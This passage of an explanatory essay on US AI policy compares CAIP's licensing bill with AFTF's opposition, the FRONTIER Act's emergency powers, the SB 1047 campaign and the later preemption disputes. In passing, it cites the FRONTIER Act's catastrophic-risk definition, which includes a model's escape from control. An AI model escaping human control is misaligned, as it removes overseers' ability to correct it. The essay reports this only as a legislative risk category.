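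Jules Robins, the reader who had welcomed the bill's caution about permits, accepted that the bill could lead to overreach but doubted that any framework could adapt to such large unknowns without that risk. Robins wanted fewer checks in some places and complained, for example, that confidentiality rules could stop the agency's Deputy Administrator for Public Interest from acting.

### The safeguards in later bills

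The Center for AI Policy kept emergency powers in its 2025 redraft, which it said included compensation for innocent parties. In 2026, members of Congress wrote their own emergency power.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, first released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, it combined rules for frontier AI with sections on the workforce, free speech and international cooperation. After seven weeks of revision, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described it as the core of the earlier draft without the sections that seemed meant to attract votes.

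Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's work on a frontier model, including its internal use, after finding that the work posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. This definition is much more specific than the RAAIA's "major security risks."

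The bill would not apply to Ashdown, because it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, 20 times what Ashdown used. For models above that threshold, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order issued on March 1 would expire on April 15, and a final order that took effect that day would expire on July 14. The secretary could renew the final order only by making a new finding.

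Each order would have to name the developer and the models, describe the danger, and state the conditions for lifting it, so a secretary who wanted to halt the whole industry would have to make a separate case against each developer. The secretary could suspend or restrict work, but would have no power to impose a general moratorium and no catch-all power like the RAAIA's. A developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Congress would receive every order.

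The FRONTIER Act is looser in one respect. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions no limit on the number of renewals, so a secretary could apparently keep a model shut down for years by making new findings. The RAAIA would have required Congress to agree after one year. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary also would not need the approval of the president or of the bill's new under secretary for AI security.

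Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the act. This limit matters because the Trump administration had just used export controls against Anthropic, a move the Center for American Progress called an implicit threat to all future frontier models. But an administration could avoid the limit by citing some other ground. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, likewise paired an emergency authority with prompt review by a judge.

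An order under the FRONTIER Act would take effect as soon as the developer received it, and the developer could challenge it only afterward. A law with stricter limits on the government could require it to persuade a judge first. This need not be slow, because judges can issue temporary orders within hours. But the government would need to have its evidence ready, and the developer would probably hold most of that evidence.

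## How each group described the other, and what followed

AFTF and CAIP do not appear to have debated each other or answered each other by name in print. Their staff may well have met, since both groups were lobbying Congress about the same kind of law in the spring of 2024. In their public statements, AFTF wrote about the whole movement to which CAIP belonged, and CAIP answered critics of its bill who did not work for AFTF.

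### AFTF's description of its opponents

In its manifesto, Alliance for the Future said that "highly-motivated, well-funded activists" wanted dystopian measures to slow or stop AI. It wrote that they came from established research centers, universities and think tanks, with billions of dollars behind them and connections in Washington, London and Brussels. It called them "techno-nihilists," who dwell on fears of a technology and ignore its benefits, and compared them to people who once wanted to stop electricity, cars and vaccines.

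Chau held much the same view before AFTF existed. In his 2023 commentary for From the New World, *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, he discussed a paper about regulating frontier AI, which he attributed to people affiliated with effective altruism. The paper named three problems: models develop unexpected capabilities, are hard to deploy safely and spread easily. Chau read all three as synonyms for freedom. He described the last, for example, as the First Amendment right to share machine learning. He gave the paper some credit, calling it "a competent crackdown strategy" that targeted AI and hardware companies and left normal users alone. The RAAIA targeted the same companies, so this is probably the best guide to what Chau would have said about it, though he was writing about a different plan.

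Three weeks before CAIP announced the bill, Chau appeared on political commentator Richard Hanania's podcast. According to *The Threat of AI Regulation with Brian Chau* (Hanania, 2024), Chau argued that many "doomers" rely on flawed analogies and know little about the underlying technology. Green-Lowe would have conceded part of this about himself, since he has coded neural networks but says he will win no awards for technical innovation. But CAIP later employed a computer scientist with four years of research experience to help set the bill's thresholds.

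### Money and motives

The claim about funding was fair for the movement but wrong for CAIP. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* put Open Philanthropy's spending on preventing harm from future AI models at more than $330 million. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year at its largest, and Green-Lowe listed Open Philanthropy among the funders that turned him down in 2025. His long involvement in effective altruism ties him to the movement, but it did not give CAIP access to the movement's largest fortune.

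AFTF's finances are harder to check because no list of its donors has turned up, and the law does not require a 501(c)(4) to publish one. Its tie to effective accelerationism is better documented, since AFTF introduces Verdon as a founder of that movement. But he holds only one of three board seats, so calling it "the accelerationists' lobby" overstates the connection.

AFTF also suspected established companies of wanting regulation to keep out rivals. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave some basis for this in May 2023 when he asked senators to create a licensing agency. A year later, however, much of the industry's lobbying opposed strict rules. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a 2024 Politico article, described a loosely coordinated campaign against strict safety rules, led by IBM and Meta, that also included Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz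 and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. AFTF was therefore on the same side as several of the industry's largest companies on licensing. This weakens the suggestion that incumbents were behind proposals like CAIP's, but AFTF could still be right that permits would favor them, because a rule can help large companies that never asked for it.

### CAIP's description of itself and its critics

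The Center for AI Policy called itself a "nonpartisan research organization." "Nonpartisan" was accurate, since its lobbyists had worked for members of both parties and one of the two congressional candidates it endorsed was Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican. "Research organization" was an exaggeration for a group that, by Green-Lowe's count in May 2025, had held 406 congressional meetings and published 14 research papers. In his fundraising appeal, Green-Lowe more candidly described the mission as persuading Congress directly to pass strong safety laws.

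CAIP's best-known answer to a critic was Green-Lowe's letter about Chilson's article. In it, CAIP accused Chilson of misleading readers about the bill but did not mention his funding or motives.

Green-Lowe wrote in 2025 that the press used to depict AI safety work as "a naive or corrupt pet project" of billionaires, and that CAIP had helped change this by cultivating journalists. He said advocates were now being cast as heroes. He was asking for donations at the time and gave no measure of the change.

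### Chau's campaign against SB 1047

Chau's most sustained campaign was against a different bill, California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, two months before CAIP announced the RAAIA. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as the first state or national bill to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models. Its co-sponsors included the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that was separate from CAIP despite the similar name. Kraus and another CAIP employee had previously worked with the center.

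After the state senate passed the bill on May 21, Chau called for its defeat in his newsletter, From the New World. He warned that it would give control to "unelected decels," using accelerationist slang for people who want to slow technology down. His main objections would also have applied to the RAAIA, usually more strongly.

| Chau's objection to SB 1047 | The matching feature of the RAAIA |
|---|---|
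| A new state agency would live on developers' fees | A new federal agency would live on fines and fees |
| The threshold of 10^26 FLOP would catch more companies every year | Registration would begin at 10^24 FLOP, a hundred times lower |
| Developers could face felony perjury charges over their filings | Several felonies would carry 10 to 25 years in prison |
| Developers would answer for modified copies of open models | Open models above the high-concern line could hardly get a permit |

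The table shows how easily the arguments against one bill apply to the other, but it is not evidence that Chau made the comparison himself.

Some of Chau's objections were sound. Computing power was getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold would reach smaller companies over time, and a clause covering models of "similar or greater performance" could catch an efficient startup even sooner. His liability example was weaker. He imagined a criminal adding a malware link to a harmless introductory email written by a model, and suggested that the model's developer could be liable. But the bill was concerned with mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million, far beyond the harm of an ordinary email scam. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* complained that critics had misrepresented a fairly good bill to make it sound bad, much as Green-Lowe had complained about Chilson.

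Chau's harshest labels were for the Center for AI Safety, which he called an "extremist organization" and "SBF-funded," after Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The center had received FTX money, but the exchange collapsed in November 2022, well before the bill existed. The link to Moskovitz was current, since Semafor also listed the center among Open Philanthropy's grantees. Chau's evidence of extremism was the center's belief that AI could cause human extinction, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the center's 2023 statement calling that risk a global priority.

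Chau reported in From the New World that by early July, more than 140 startups led by Y Combinator, a startup investor, had signed a letter against the bill. Andreessen Horowitz and the AI Alliance, a group of companies and university labs, had also publicly opposed it. Meanwhile, Chau was hosting "AI Bloomers" gatherings in Washington.

Wiener amended the bill in August. According to KQED, the attorney general could no longer sue a company for negligent safety practices before a catastrophe occurred, and the planned state division was gone. The first change moved the bill toward AFTF's principle that the law should act once harm has happened. Chau acknowledged an improvement on criminal liability, but in From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* he dismissed the rest as a maneuver on behalf of "Doomer billionaires." He argued that the division had been eliminated "in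 name only," because a Board of Frontier Models would remain. He had a point, since the board would still have set rules, though inside an existing agency. He also accused Wiener of delaying the changes until August to control the story, but offered no evidence. Wiener told KQED that he had made them largely to improve the bill's chances during a budget deficit.

### Who defeated the two bills

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Chau had wanted the veto, but there is little sign that he caused it. In August, Fortune (2024) reported that eight members of Congress had urged a veto and that Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, had called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed." Green-Lowe blamed pressure from California's congressional delegation. Alliance for the Future's notice of the veto cited bipartisan opposition from Pelosi, Democrats on the House science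 committee and the Republican Jay Obernolte.

Newsom's stated reasons also differed from Chau's. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that its rules did not depend on where a model was used. Chau would have welcomed attention to particular uses, but not the implication that smaller models might need regulating too.

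AFTF can claim even less credit in the case of the RAAIA. The bill never had a sponsor for AFTF to dissuade. Obernolte, who led the House task force on AI, told Politico in April 2024 that licensing frontier AI was "the wrong path," and the article linked the growing skepticism in Congress to months of lobbying by IBM and its allies. AFTF may have influenced some offices in private, but nothing on record shows a legislator rejecting CAIP's bill because of AFTF.

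AFTF had a clearer influence on preemption. After the veto, Dean Ball used his Hyperdimensional post *California Hold My Beer* to announce the proposal he had written with Chau and Lindberg. Ball joined the White House science office in 2025 and worked on the administration's AI Action Plan. This is the most visible connection between AFTF's work and federal policy, although Ball had many ideas of his own and many larger groups also wanted preemption.

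### CAIP's closure

CAIP reached its full staff of ten in January 2025, but by May it had about $150,000 left, enough to cover roughly one month's costs. Green-Lowe wrote that its reputation among AI safety donors seemed to have "quietly plummeted" and that its funding had fallen by more than half. Eight funders had turned him down, and he said none gave a specific criticism of CAIP's work. Some preferred other projects or no longer thought politics was an effective route to safety, and others had heard from third parties that CAIP was not a good use of money.

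One reader of Green-Lowe's appeal slept on it and gave $10,000. Another cautioned that if every major funder has turned down a prominent group, there is usually a reason, which funders have little incentive to make public. None of the reasons Green-Lowe reported for the rejections involved AFTF or any other opponent of regulation.

Green-Lowe defended CAIP's record by pointing to small gains. Three congressional offices had accepted its edits to their bills, though he would not name the offices and none of the bills passed. CAIP had also endorsed about a dozen other bills, including one on screening orders for synthetic DNA, for which it was the only listed supporter. These gains are mostly impossible to verify, but they are more than the RAAIA achieved.

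CAIP shut down around the start of June 2025. Kraus announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that it was "shuttering operations due to a lack of funding" and would be essentially closed for the foreseeable future, though new donations might still revive it. No sign of a revival has turned up. In CAIP's last normal week, its staff finished estimating what the 2025 redraft would cost the public and private sectors.

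The central idea of that redraft was mandatory audits. The California State Senate credits Illinois with passing, in 2026, the first law to require third-party safety auditors. California and New York had passed their own AI safety laws in 2025. There is no evidence that Illinois borrowed the idea from CAIP.

### AFTF after 2024

Chau left AFTF after the SB 1047 campaign, but the group gives no date or reason. Since then, AFTF has mainly advocated federal preemption of state AI laws. In a May 28, 2025 letter signed by Metzger, Alliance for the Future (2025) asked the Senate to keep a House budget bill provision that would have paused new state laws aimed specifically at AI. It argued that more than a thousand AI bills were pending in the states and that general laws on consumer protection, civil rights and public safety would still apply.

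The Senate removed the provision. Alliance for the Future's *After Reconciliation* called this a serious loss and argued that nobody would expect each state to set its own standards for aviation safety or nuclear research. The comparison supports uniform national rules, but it is awkward for AFTF because federal agencies certify aircraft designs and license nuclear reactors before they can be used. That is much closer to CAIP's permits than to the approach AFTF favors. The manifesto had used nuclear energy as a warning against regulation.

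AFTF also broadened its opposition beyond laws on catastrophic risk. In September 2025, *AFTF's Comment on State Laws Having Adverse Effects* objected to two California statutes on disclosure of bots and AI-generated content.

In January 2026, Alliance for the Future (AFTF) joined a coalition asking Congress for temporary preemption. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) lists Siefring for AFTF directly after Chilson, who had led the public attack on the RAAIA. Americans for Prosperity belongs to Koch's political network, but signing the same letter is not evidence of funding. The group's tone had changed since the manifesto. In *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption*, it accepted that AI should be governed and asked how to do so in a way that would last.

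The White House published legislative proposals on March 20, 2026. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, explains that the proposals went beyond earlier strategy documents by asking Congress to pass specific laws. Alliance for the Future's *AFTF Applauds the National Policy Framework for AI* praised them for addressing "real harms, not speculative or imaginary ones." The same disagreement about risk had divided AFTF from CAIP, which was no longer active by then.

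Preemption was still contested in June 2026, when 203 legislators from 42 states urged Congress to reject a three-year version in the Obernolte–Trahan discussion draft, according to Senator Mike Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). By then, much richer organizations had taken over the political fight. Leading the Future, a political action committee opposed to AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million, over 60 times what CAIP had needed for a year. In October 2026, Hashim and Irwin reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the committee had received no new donations in the latest quarter, while committees favoring AI safety had become a major source of campaign money.
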